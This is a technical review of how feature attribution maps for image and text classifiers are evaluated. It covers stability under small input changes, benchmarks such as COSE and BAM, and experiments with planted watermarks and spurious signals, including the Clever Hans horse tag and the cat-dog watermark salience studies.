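The number of pixels matters as well. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a model $g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a smooth curve. If the image changes by a small amount $\delta$, each gradient score changes, relative to its size, by

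$$\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\, w^\top \delta$$

Suppose the $n$ weights are equal in size and $w$ has length 1. Moving every pixel value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign gives $w^\top\delta = 0.01\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.28 for a 28 by 28 image but 3.9 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. In their experiments, the small CIFAR-10 images were indeed more robust than the ImageNet photographs. In this simple model, the same change also moves the prediction. In deeper networks, the direction that changes the map can differ from the one that changes the prediction, so an attacker can change the map without changing the prediction.

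A ReLU network's surfaces consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. To smooth the kinks, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU, while computing the map, with

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$. With $\beta = 1$, the slope of softplus rises only from 0.475 to 0.525 between $z = -0.1$ and $z = 0.1$. With $\beta = 100$, it rises from almost 0 to almost 1 over the same interval. The bound on curvature is proportional to $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ limits how far an attacker can turn the gradient.

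Smoothing with $\beta$ around 1 largely restored the original maps of manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were also harder to attack directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. However, the smoothed map describes a smoothed network rather than the one that made the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues observed that gradient maps look more like those of guided backpropagation and LRP as $\beta$ falls. Those methods can lose information about the class, so some of the added stability may come from losing detail about the model.

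### Unstable maps of unstable functions

A map can change abruptly and still be right. Let $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and compare the inputs $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$. The output is 1 for both, but the gradient switches from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ because a different feature sets the output. Ghorbani and colleagues agree that the gradient correctly measures sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and they attribute the fragility to the network. They still consider it a practical problem, because a doctor might use a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

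This defence has limits. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures how well attributions predict the effect of a random change $I$ to the input:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top a(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

It proves that if a map is much more sensitive than the model to small changes in the input, the map's infidelity must be high somewhere near that input. A correct gradient can therefore be a poor guide to the effects of larger changes. Stability and faithfulness needn't conflict. Sarpong and Commey note that, under certain conditions, averaging a map over nearby inputs makes it more stable without increasing its infidelity.

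Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the attribution method's instability from the model's by comparing only inputs with similar scores for the predicted class, which they produce with a generative network. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last on a well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth on a poorly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, and did so on handwritten digits and chest X-rays too.

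A consistent ranking doesn't resolve the objection, because similar scores can have different causes, as in the $\max$ example. The class score could also differ by up to 5 in the images shown. If the other scores stay fixed, a drop of 5 divides the odds of the class by about 150, which is a large change in behaviour. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, measured by how well the attributions of random groups of pixels matched the effect of removing them.

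If a model uses different evidence after a harmless change, a steadier attribution method can only hide that. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) instead trains the model so that its attributions move with the image. This may produce a better model, but it can't help check a model already in use.

### Why stability alone is not enough

The easiest way to minimise a map's sensitivity is to make it constant, as Subhash and colleagues point out. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, therefore combine two scores. Consistency is the average structural similarity (SSIM) between maps when a change to the image leaves the predicted class the same. After a flip, shift or rotation, they reverse the transformation on the map before comparing. Sensitivity is the average of $1 - \text{SSIM}$ when the predicted class changes, whether because of a change to the image or because they used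 the network from an earlier stage of training. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A blank map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0. An ordinary average would be 0.5. COSE is also low when the imbalance is less extreme. For example, a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.1 give a COSE of 0.18.

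Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on convolutional networks and transformers with five image datasets. Grad-CAM had the highest overall COSE, at 64.7%, and ranked first in 65% of the settings. BlurIG, a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image, came second with 63.2%. Grad-CAM did worse on photographs of similar bird species. It scored 44.0% on these with a ResNet-50, while integrated gradients scored 60.1%, perhaps because Grad-CAM's broad highlights can't separate small details.

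A blank map can't score well on COSE, but the sensitivity half of the score, like the randomisation tests, rewards any change in the map, even one in the wrong place. COSE also relies on predicted labels. If a watermark raises the probability of "horse" from 55% to 95%, the label stays the same, so COSE penalises the map for changing, even though it should change in a paired test.

### Stability benchmarks from 2026

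Many stability tests don't check whether the prediction stayed the same. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) keeps only pairs of original and altered images with the same predicted class. It tests four attribution methods on four networks, using about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The paper reports that without this filter, up to 99% of the comparisons would have been between maps for different predictions. On average, the prediction stayed the same in only 0.1% of pairs after a 20-pixel shift, 0.8% after brightening and 34.5% after added noise.

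These figures reflect the setup more than ordinary use. The networks weren't trained on CIFAR-10 or COCO. For CIFAR-10, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarged tiny images sevenfold and kept the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and for COCO they replaced the final layer. The retention figures also conflict. The paper reports an average retention of 63.3% for ImageNet, but the highest rates it lists for the five kinds of change average only 41%. The case for filtering is sound, but 99% isn't a reliable estimate of how often it matters.

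On ImageNet, the retained pairs gave these averages:

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The paper lists the rank correlations on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no correlation. The table converts them back to the usual scale of −1 to 1, where integrated gradients' score of 0.60, which looks moderate, becomes a weak 0.21. Grad-CAM probably leads partly because its coarse grid absorbs small local changes.

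Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also conclude that rotations and shifts disturb maps more than changes in brightness or noise do. But unlike COSE, their formulas compare the two maps without reversing the rotation. A map that correctly turns with the horse gets a lower score, so the comparison can't show that the methods handle rotation badly.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a broader reliability index. They measure the average distance $\Delta$ between an explanation and the explanations obtained after a small change, and compute

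$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

An attribution map should stay the same when the change is added noise, a duplicated feature, a later stage of training or the next step in a time series. A constant explanation therefore scores a perfect 1, but its top-ranked features had no predictive value in a follow-up test. Gradient times input scored only 0.21 for stability over time, yet its top features explained 87% of the variation. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient.

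Their results cast doubt on whether it is even necessary in the form they measure. MCIR, the method they favour, has zero drift by construction, so its perfect scores aren't an experimental finding. On all three datasets in their main comparison, random explanations drifted less from one time step to the next than those from integrated gradients, SHAP or DeepLIFT. For recordings of brain activity, the drift was 0.004 for random explanations and 0.024 for integrated gradients.

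## Experiments on models trained to rely on a known factor

Most of the networks in the tests so far learned from ordinary data, so nobody knew exactly which factors they relied on. An experimenter who controls the training data can make a factor useful to one network and useless to another, much as the null block is useless in BlockMNIST. The experimenter then changes the factor, measures how strongly each network's output responds, and compares the two networks' maps of the same images. Because the images are the same, any difference between the maps comes from the networks.

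### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a benchmark called BAM by pasting objects cut from photographs into pictures of places. BAM has ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests and bedrooms. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000. The object is between a third and half the size of the scene and appears at a random position.

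Every image has an object label and a scene label. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both on complete images and on each half alone:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The two figures near 10% are weak evidence about these particular networks, because each object appears equally often in each scene. An object on grey therefore gives no clue to the scene, and any network would have to guess. The stronger evidence is that each network did slightly better without the irrelevant half of the picture, so it didn't need that half.

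Yang and Kim also trained ten more scene networks to get different degrees of reliance. In the training data for one network, every bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene class had this feature. For the next, dogs were in every image of two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests identifies the class, while a dog that appears everywhere is useless. To measure reliance, they removed the dogs from test images of bamboo forests:

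| Classes with dogs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Drop (points) | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 14 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The training data changed in equal steps, but reliance stayed fairly high until dogs were in six classes and then almost vanished. Anyone who used the number of classes as a stand-in for reliance would have expected the maps to fade gradually and marked down a method that correctly showed a sudden change.

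### Three scores

BAM's scores use the average attribution inside the object's region $R$, after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1:

$$g(f, x) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} a_i(x; f)$$

Let $G(f)$ be the average of $g(f, x)$ over correctly classified images. The model contrast score compares two networks on the same images, where $f_1$ relies on the object more than $f_2$ does:

$$\text{MCS} = G(f_1) - G(f_2)$$

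The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. Removing the objects made this network slightly more accurate, so Yang and Kim reason that an object should get less credit than the piece of scenery it covers. If $x^0$ is the bare scene and $x^1$ the scene with an object, the rate is the fraction of pairs in which

$$g(f, x^1) < g(f, x^0)$$

The input independence rate tests whether a map ignores a visible patch $\delta$ that has almost no effect on the output. It is the fraction of images in which

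$$\frac{|g(f, x + \delta) - g(f, x)|}{g(f, x)} < 0.1$$

To make the patch, Yang and Kim start from a picture of a dog and adjust its pixels until adding the patch to an image barely changes the network's score for any class. The patch still looks like a dog. In one example, adding it moved the vector of class scores by a distance of 0.2, while the vector had a length of 31.9.

Here is an example with invented numbers for four images:

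| Image | Object network, dog present | Scene network, dog present | Scene network, dog absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The object network's average is 0.65 and the scene network's is 0.25, so the model contrast score is 0.40. In the scene network, the region gets less credit with the dog than without it in three of the four images, so the input dependence rate is 75%. For input independence, suppose a region averages 0.40 before the patch goes in. A rise to 0.43 (7.5%) passes, but a rise to 0.50 (25%) fails.

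### Which methods followed the change

The comparison included TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which scores a concept instead of producing a map. The user supplies example images of the concept, such as dogs. A linear classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates those examples from other images. TCAV measures how a class score responds to a step in that direction.

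TCAV had the highest model contrast score, closely followed by Grad-CAM. These two methods also tracked the measured drop in accuracy best across the ten dog networks. However, the drop effectively had only two levels, so this mainly shows that they could distinguish networks that used the dog from networks that didn't. The guided backpropagation maps barely changed across the series, and the outline of the dog stayed visible, as expected from a method that partly copies the image.

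Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on both input dependence, where a randomly placed region scores about 50%, and input independence. Most of the other methods assigned much more importance to the ineffective patch than to the scenery it replaced, in over 80% of images. The plain gradient had a low model contrast score, however, so its rank depends on the score used. A constant map does well on any stability test, so it would have a perfect input independence rate, but its model contrast score would be zero.

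Yang and Kim count attribution to the patch as a false positive, but some of it may be correct. The search for a patch can find pixels whose effects cancel each other out, and they kept only the positive scores, which would hide the cancellation.

### Labels that force reliance

In BAM, a network can often recognise a bamboo forest without the dog. Zhou and colleagues remove this alternative by changing the labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. They then add a watermark, or make another local edit, according to the new label. A network that ignores the edit has an expected accuracy of at most

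$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the original photograph carries no information about the new label, so a network that is right 95% of the time must be using the edit. On $N$ test images, the probability of reaching accuracy $p$ by luck is at most

$$\sum_{n = \lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1 - p^*)^{N - n}$$

which for 95% of 200 images is about $10^{-44}$.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way on pairs of similar bird species, using five kinds of edit: a watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted hue and a stripe of noise. Accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the networks. Attribution maps for these networks should have put nearly all the attribution in the region where the edit could appear, but no method did so consistently. SHAP, the best of the five methods tested, put an average of 69% of the attribution there, compared with 40%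 for a random map.

The maps also missed changes in how much a network relied on the edit. A network must rely more on the edit as its accuracy rises during training, but only SHAP's share of attribution for watermarks rose consistently with accuracy. Methods were better at identifying a watermark's presence as evidence than its absence. SHAP also assigned less attribution to smaller watermark text, even though the networks used it successfully. Zhou and colleagues find this worrying because people most need help noticing faint artefacts.

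When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird is informative too, and the edit should get a smaller share. To say how much smaller, Zhou and colleagues apply the Shapley formula, on which SHAP is based, to accuracy. Let $a(M)$ be the accuracy available from the edited region alone, $a(O)$ from the rest of the image, and $a(\varnothing)$ from nothing. The edited region's value is

$$v(M) = \tfrac12\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

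For a perfect network, $a(M) = a(M \cup O) = 1$, $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$ and $a(O) \le r$. The values of the two parts add up to 0.5, so the region's share should be at least $1.5 - r$, which is 80% at $r = 0.7$. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, and the plain gradient stayed near the predicted range on images that had a watermark. The other edits showed no such trend, even with SHAP. The missing trend is weaker evidence against the maps than the result at $r = 0.5$, because the prediction concerns accuracy over a dataset and a map explains the score of one image.

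High accuracy also doesn't prove that a network ignores everything except the edit. Suppose a network's score is $3w + b$, where $w$ is 1 with a watermark and 0 without, and $b$ is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the bird. If the network classifies scores above 1.5 as positive, it is always right, but the bird still affects the score, so a correct map should give it some credit. Zhou and colleagues accept that other features may influence a network but consider the effect small. Such influence could lower the share of attribution that a correct map assigns to the edit, but it is less likely to explain why the same method finds one kind of edit much better than another.

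The experimenters ran a similar test on attention weights, which a text model uses to combine information from different words. These weights are part of the model, so they aren't post-hoc. The experimenters gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so that only these words could predict the label. The model was over 97% accurate, but these words got only 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the text. However, the model mixed information between neighbouring words before it applied the weights, so attention to "beer" could have carried information from the "the" before it.

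### Backgrounds, tags and blur

In two studies, Adebayo and others tested whether explanations can expose a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures told the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy when no animal was present.

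They used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare maps from 15 methods with two targets. One target gave all the credit to the background and none to the animal. The other weighted that background mask by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. Similarity to this weighted target ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and they took this as evidence that the methods identify the spurious background. But the two methods with the highest similarity to the weighted target, VarGrad (0.98) and SmoothGrad-Squared (0.89), had by far the lowest similarity to the plain one (0.08 and 0.06). The weighted target is also easy to match without describing the network. For example, an edge detector's map of a bamboo forest would look much the same with or without a dog in front, except where the dog was.

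The later study has a control network, which makes its results easier to interpret. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs (to name the breed). They added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To measure a network's reliance on one of these signals, they added it to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the fraction of these images whose prediction switched to the signal's class. They classified a network as spurious if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

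Their detection measure is the similarity between a spurious network's map of a tagged image and a target that credits only the tag. One of their false-alarm measures makes the same comparison for a normal network, which should give the tag little credit. The results for the tag were:

| Method | Bone age: spurious / normal | Knee: spurious / normal | Dog breed: spurious / normal |
|---|---|---|---|
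| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Most of the similarity between the maps and the tag remained when the network ignored the tag. Without the normal networks for comparison, all four methods would seem to detect the tag fairly well. On dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps matched the tag slightly better for the network that didn't use it. Guided backpropagation had the highest detection scores and the most false alarms on average.

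Blur was harder to detect, with a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 between the spurious networks' maps and the blurred region. An appendix gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on bone age, so the size of this failure is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues' methods also performed poorly on edits less distinct than a watermark.

### When the user doesn't know the signal

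A developer who has never thought of the hospital tag may only look at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps that spurious and normal networks gave for clean images. If the maps look alike, nothing in them would alert the developer. In the tag experiments, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods. They conclude that none of these maps would reveal the problem, although the lower range is mostly weak similarity on their own scale. The conclusion may still be right, because a developer usually has only one network, with no other to compare it to, and two normal networks trained from different random starts might also differ by this much. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) addresses that uncertainty with OSCAR, which ranks image regions over a whole dataset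 and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of several models.

A related difficulty arises when a model makes an error because the signal is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training images. When the network misclassified an image without the patch, Grad-CAM's map of that image couldn't show the patch. Attributing the prediction to pixels in the training images revealed it, and the patch's share of the attribution grew as the experimenters added it to more of those images.

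Both studies by Adebayo and colleagues also tested people. In the 2020 study, 54 participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings for a normal network were 4 with the plain gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a network that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but they rejected this network less firmly than networks that made obvious mistakes, which they judged mainly by their wrong predictions.

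The 2022 study had 200 participants and warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 3 for one trained on a spurious signal, with or without the warning. Without explanations, unwarned participants gave both networks a median of 4. So the maps may have made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the spurious network. Only warned participants who saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV had an advantage because someone had already chosen the spurious signal as a concept to test.

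Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the claim that maps are uninformative about unknown signals. They show that the SSIM measures barely separate good maps from noise. In a toy task, an ideal map had a detection score of 1.000 and a random one 0.965. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks and, instead of using SSIM, trained a classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it. They tested the classifier on maps from networks it hadn't seen, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

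With integrated gradients, the classifier was right for 72% to 83% of maps on simple flat shapes and 99% to 100% on rendered three-dimensional ones. On the rendered shapes, it succeeded even with clean images from classes unrelated to the signal, where people could see no obvious sign. The maps therefore contain information about how the network was trained, but they could still highlight the wrong place, since a classifier could learn just as well from maps that were all flipped left to right. The classifier also had thousands of labelled examples involving the same signal, which a developer facing an unknown signal wouldn't have.

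### Checking that the network learned the factor

The main objection to all these experiments is that planting a factor in the data doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. A map that leaves the factor blank may then be correct. The studies check this in different ways:

| Study | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Kim | Remove the dog from bamboo forests | Accuracy falls by up to 21 points |
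| Zhou and colleagues | Compare accuracy with the limit for a network that ignores the edit | Above 95%, against a limit of 50% |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Show backgrounds without animals | 97% accuracy |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Add the signal to images of other classes | More than 85% switch class |

The background test is the weakest of these. It shows that the network can classify by background alone, but not that it ignores the animal when both are present. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate on animals alone, so a target attribution that gives the background all the credit is wrong for such a network. They also point out that removing a dog from an image leaves a dog-shaped hole, which still reveals the dog.

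They have a similar doubt about BAM, because removing half the picture creates an off-distribution input. This matters less for the object and scene networks, which stayed accurate on the altered pictures, than for the networks that lost accuracy when the dog was removed. The label method avoids the problem by never testing on damaged images. The spurious score measures the factor's effect most directly because it adds the signal and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, but it records only whether the label switched.

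In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up words into film reviews and online comments and let those words determine the label. In one version a single word was enough, in another it counted only alongside a second word, and in a third the order of two words mattered. Networks trained on the altered texts were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts labelled by the same rule. Networks trained on the original texts scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Some popular attribution settings ranked the planted words poorly, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT.

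Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, trained networks on pictures of ships in which the hull colour, the background or a small watermark was correlated with the label. Changing the hull colour flipped 39% of correct predictions and changing the background flipped 43%, but changing the watermark flipped only 8%. The networks had mostly failed to learn the watermark, so it would have been a mistake to penalise an attribution map for not highlighting it.

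Mohammad and Younis also used training methods designed to remove such shortcuts, which produced networks that relied on them to different measured degrees. The best method reduced the flip rate for hull colour from 39% to 12%. They report that maps from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and RISE shifted by 0.05 or less across the training methods, while the flip rate varied by 0.27. The two numbers are on different scales, so they need not be equal. *Hide and Seek* (2026) found closer agreement for scores assigned to named concepts. Over 11 shortcut rates from 0% to 100%, its scores had correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 with a measured accuracy gap on two image datasets.

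## Do maps show what the model learned or what stands out in the image?

The best-known case of an attribution map exposing an unwanted factor involves a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises the edge patterns in small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

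The neural network's maps marked the horse and rider, but on some images the Fisher vector model's maps marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then searched the dataset and found similar tags on about 20% of the horse pictures. To check that the tag mattered, they edited a few images. Erasing it made the Fisher vector model fail to detect the horse, and adding it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow made the model predict "horse". When they erased the tag, the map also stopped marking the corner, while the rest of the map stayed the same. The neural network's output and map hardly changed.

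Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that explanations let people judge what strategy a model has learned. That conclusion is well supported for this classifier because the edits confirmed what the maps suggested. But this doesn't show that a model relies on a watermark whenever a map highlights it. Showing that would require a similar model that ignores the watermark, and a map of that model that leaves the watermark blank. The neural network is a weak substitute because it had a different design and the researchers explained it with different LRP rules.

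### Cats, dogs and one watermark

Clark and colleagues ran that comparison in *Feature salience*, training the same kind of network with and without a reason to use a watermark. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset:

- Class-linked: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a translucent white logo with lettering.
- Balanced: 50% of the dogs and 50% of the cats have it.
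- Watermark-free: none of the pictures have it.

For each version, they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starts. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture (50% if it guesses).

| Training images | Class-linked test images | Balanced test images | Watermark-free test images |
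|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Watermark-free | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The class-linked networks did best when the watermark indicated the class and lost 13 points when it didn't, which is good evidence that they had learned a shortcut. They lost less on images without watermarks, probably because the missing watermark shifted every prediction towards "cat", which left much of the ranking intact.

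Clark and colleagues then made a copy of every test image with the watermark and one without, and computed maps for both. Let $W$ be the 1,983 pixels of the logo and lettering, $D$ the 16,384 pixels of the whole image, and $a_i$ the average absolute attribution of pixel $i$ over its three colour channels. The relative importance of the watermark is

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

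The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a score of 1 means the watermark gets 12% of the attribution and a score of 2 means it gets 24%. The highest possible score is 8.3.

Before looking at the scores, it helps to know what each possible influence on the maps would predict. Clark and colleagues considered five hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Expected pattern of scores |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Much higher after class-linked training than after the other two |
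| Suppression | Much higher after balanced training than after watermark-free training, but a little lower than after class-linked training |
| Outliers | High only when the test image has a watermark and the training images had none |
| Salience | High whenever the test image has a watermark, with little difference between kinds of training |
| Null | None of these patterns, or a mixture of them |

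The methods were DeconvNet, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. LRP-ε is close to the basic rule, while LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. There were also two model-free maps: the raw image, and a Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours. For pictures of dogs, adding the watermark raised the average score by these amounts:

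| Map | Class-linked training | Balanced training | Watermark-free training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| LRP-ε | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.93 | 0.65 | 1.71 |
| Laplace filter | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Raw image | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The increases for cats were slightly larger but followed the same pattern. For every method, attribution to the watermark rose even in networks whose training data did not link it to either animal, and it rose most in networks trained without the watermark. Results were similar when the watermark appeared at random positions.

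Clark and colleagues used linear mixed models, a form of regression for repeated measurements, to estimate how much of the variation in the score each influence explained. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% (DeconvNet) to 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation. The difference between class-linked and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%, although it was statistically significant for every method. When they included the watermark-free networks, the kind of training explained 8% to 31%.

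They conclude that the maps depend much more on salience, meaning bright pixels or strong local contrast, than on what the networks have learned. They don't completely rule out the informativeness and outlier hypotheses, because training did make some difference.

### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

A white watermark has both high pixel values and sharp edges. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with an inverted encoding, in which 1 means black and 0 means white. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks performed almost exactly as well as the old ones. The Laplace filter's scores stayed the same, because it measures the size of the difference between neighbouring pixels, while the raw image's scores for the watermark fell.

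The results differed by attribution method. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the score in all three groups of networks. With integrated gradients, it lowered the score after class-linked and balanced training but made no visible difference after watermark-free training. With DeconvNet and LRP-αβ, it still raised the score. Clark and colleagues infer that pixel values generally influence the maps more than edges do.

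The input multiplier explains much of this. With a zero reference, inverting the encoding changes the reference from black to white. Methods that use the multiplier, such as integrated gradients and LRP-ε, then assign less attribution to a white watermark. DeconvNet has no such multiplier. But LRP-αβ also uses pixel values in its first layer, so the multiplier can't explain all of it.

"Salience" is therefore a somewhat misleading name for the effect. A white watermark is equally noticeable to a person under either encoding, but three of the five methods responded to the two encodings in opposite ways, at least after class-linked and balanced training. For those methods, the size of the numbers that encode the watermark seems to matter more than how noticeable it is.

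The second study changed the lightness of whole images. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, encoded them as hue, lightness and saturation, and set their average lightness to 0.5. In the class-linked data, they darkened half of the animals to an average of 0.33 and brightened half of the vehicles to 0.67. In the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The networks trained on class-linked data again learned a shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 96.8% on class-linked test images to 64.3% on balanced ones.

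With four of the five methods, the lightness channel got more credit in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whichever data the network had learned from. The gap was wider for class-linked networks, especially with LRP-αβ. The fifth method, DeconvNet, showed no noticeable response to lightness after balanced or baseline training, but after class-linked training its maps gave the channel slightly more credit in both darkened and brightened images. This difference between networks is desirable, because both changes were informative only in the class-linked data.

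### What the experiments leave open

Some of the changes in these maps could be correct. In the suppressor example, turning up the lights left the output unchanged, but the total of the absolute scores for the coat and the wall correctly rose from 1 to 2. Brightening an image could likewise raise the lightness channel's credit, even if the output doesn't change.

Clark and colleagues took absolute values because they wanted a general measure of importance that didn't favour one class. This suits their question about what people see in a map, but it doesn't test the direction of the attribution. In a class-linked network, adding the watermark should raise the "dog" score, and therefore the watermark's signed sum. In a balanced network, positive and negative scores on the watermark might cancel. Recomputing the scores with their signs would show whether the two kinds of network differ in this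 way.

The study also doesn't report the factor effect for each pair, which is how much adding the watermark changed the output for that image. The three datasets determine only whether the watermark is informative about the class, and the AUROC figures show only how the networks use it on average. This matters because the watermark affected even the watermark-free networks, whose AUROC fell from 89.8% to 84.7% on class-linked test images, so some of the credit it received may have been correct. The fall was smaller on balanced images, as one would expect if the watermark tended to push these networks towards "cat".

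The missing measurement is easy to make. The study already has both versions of every test image, so one could compute the direction and size scores of a paired test. It would also help to compare the maps only on pairs where the balanced networks' outputs barely changed. If the watermark still had a large signed sum in those maps, that would be stronger evidence of false credit, unless other parts of the picture cancelled its effect.

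Balanced networks may also use the watermark as a suppressor. In some pictures the lettering covers part of the animal, and a network could use the lettering to correct for how it changes the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues tested for this by comparing balanced networks with watermark-free ones. They expected suppression to give the balanced networks higher scores, but the balanced networks scored lower. This counts against suppression as the main cause of the high scores, but it doesn't show that the balanced networks ignored the watermark, because the watermark-free networks responded to it too.

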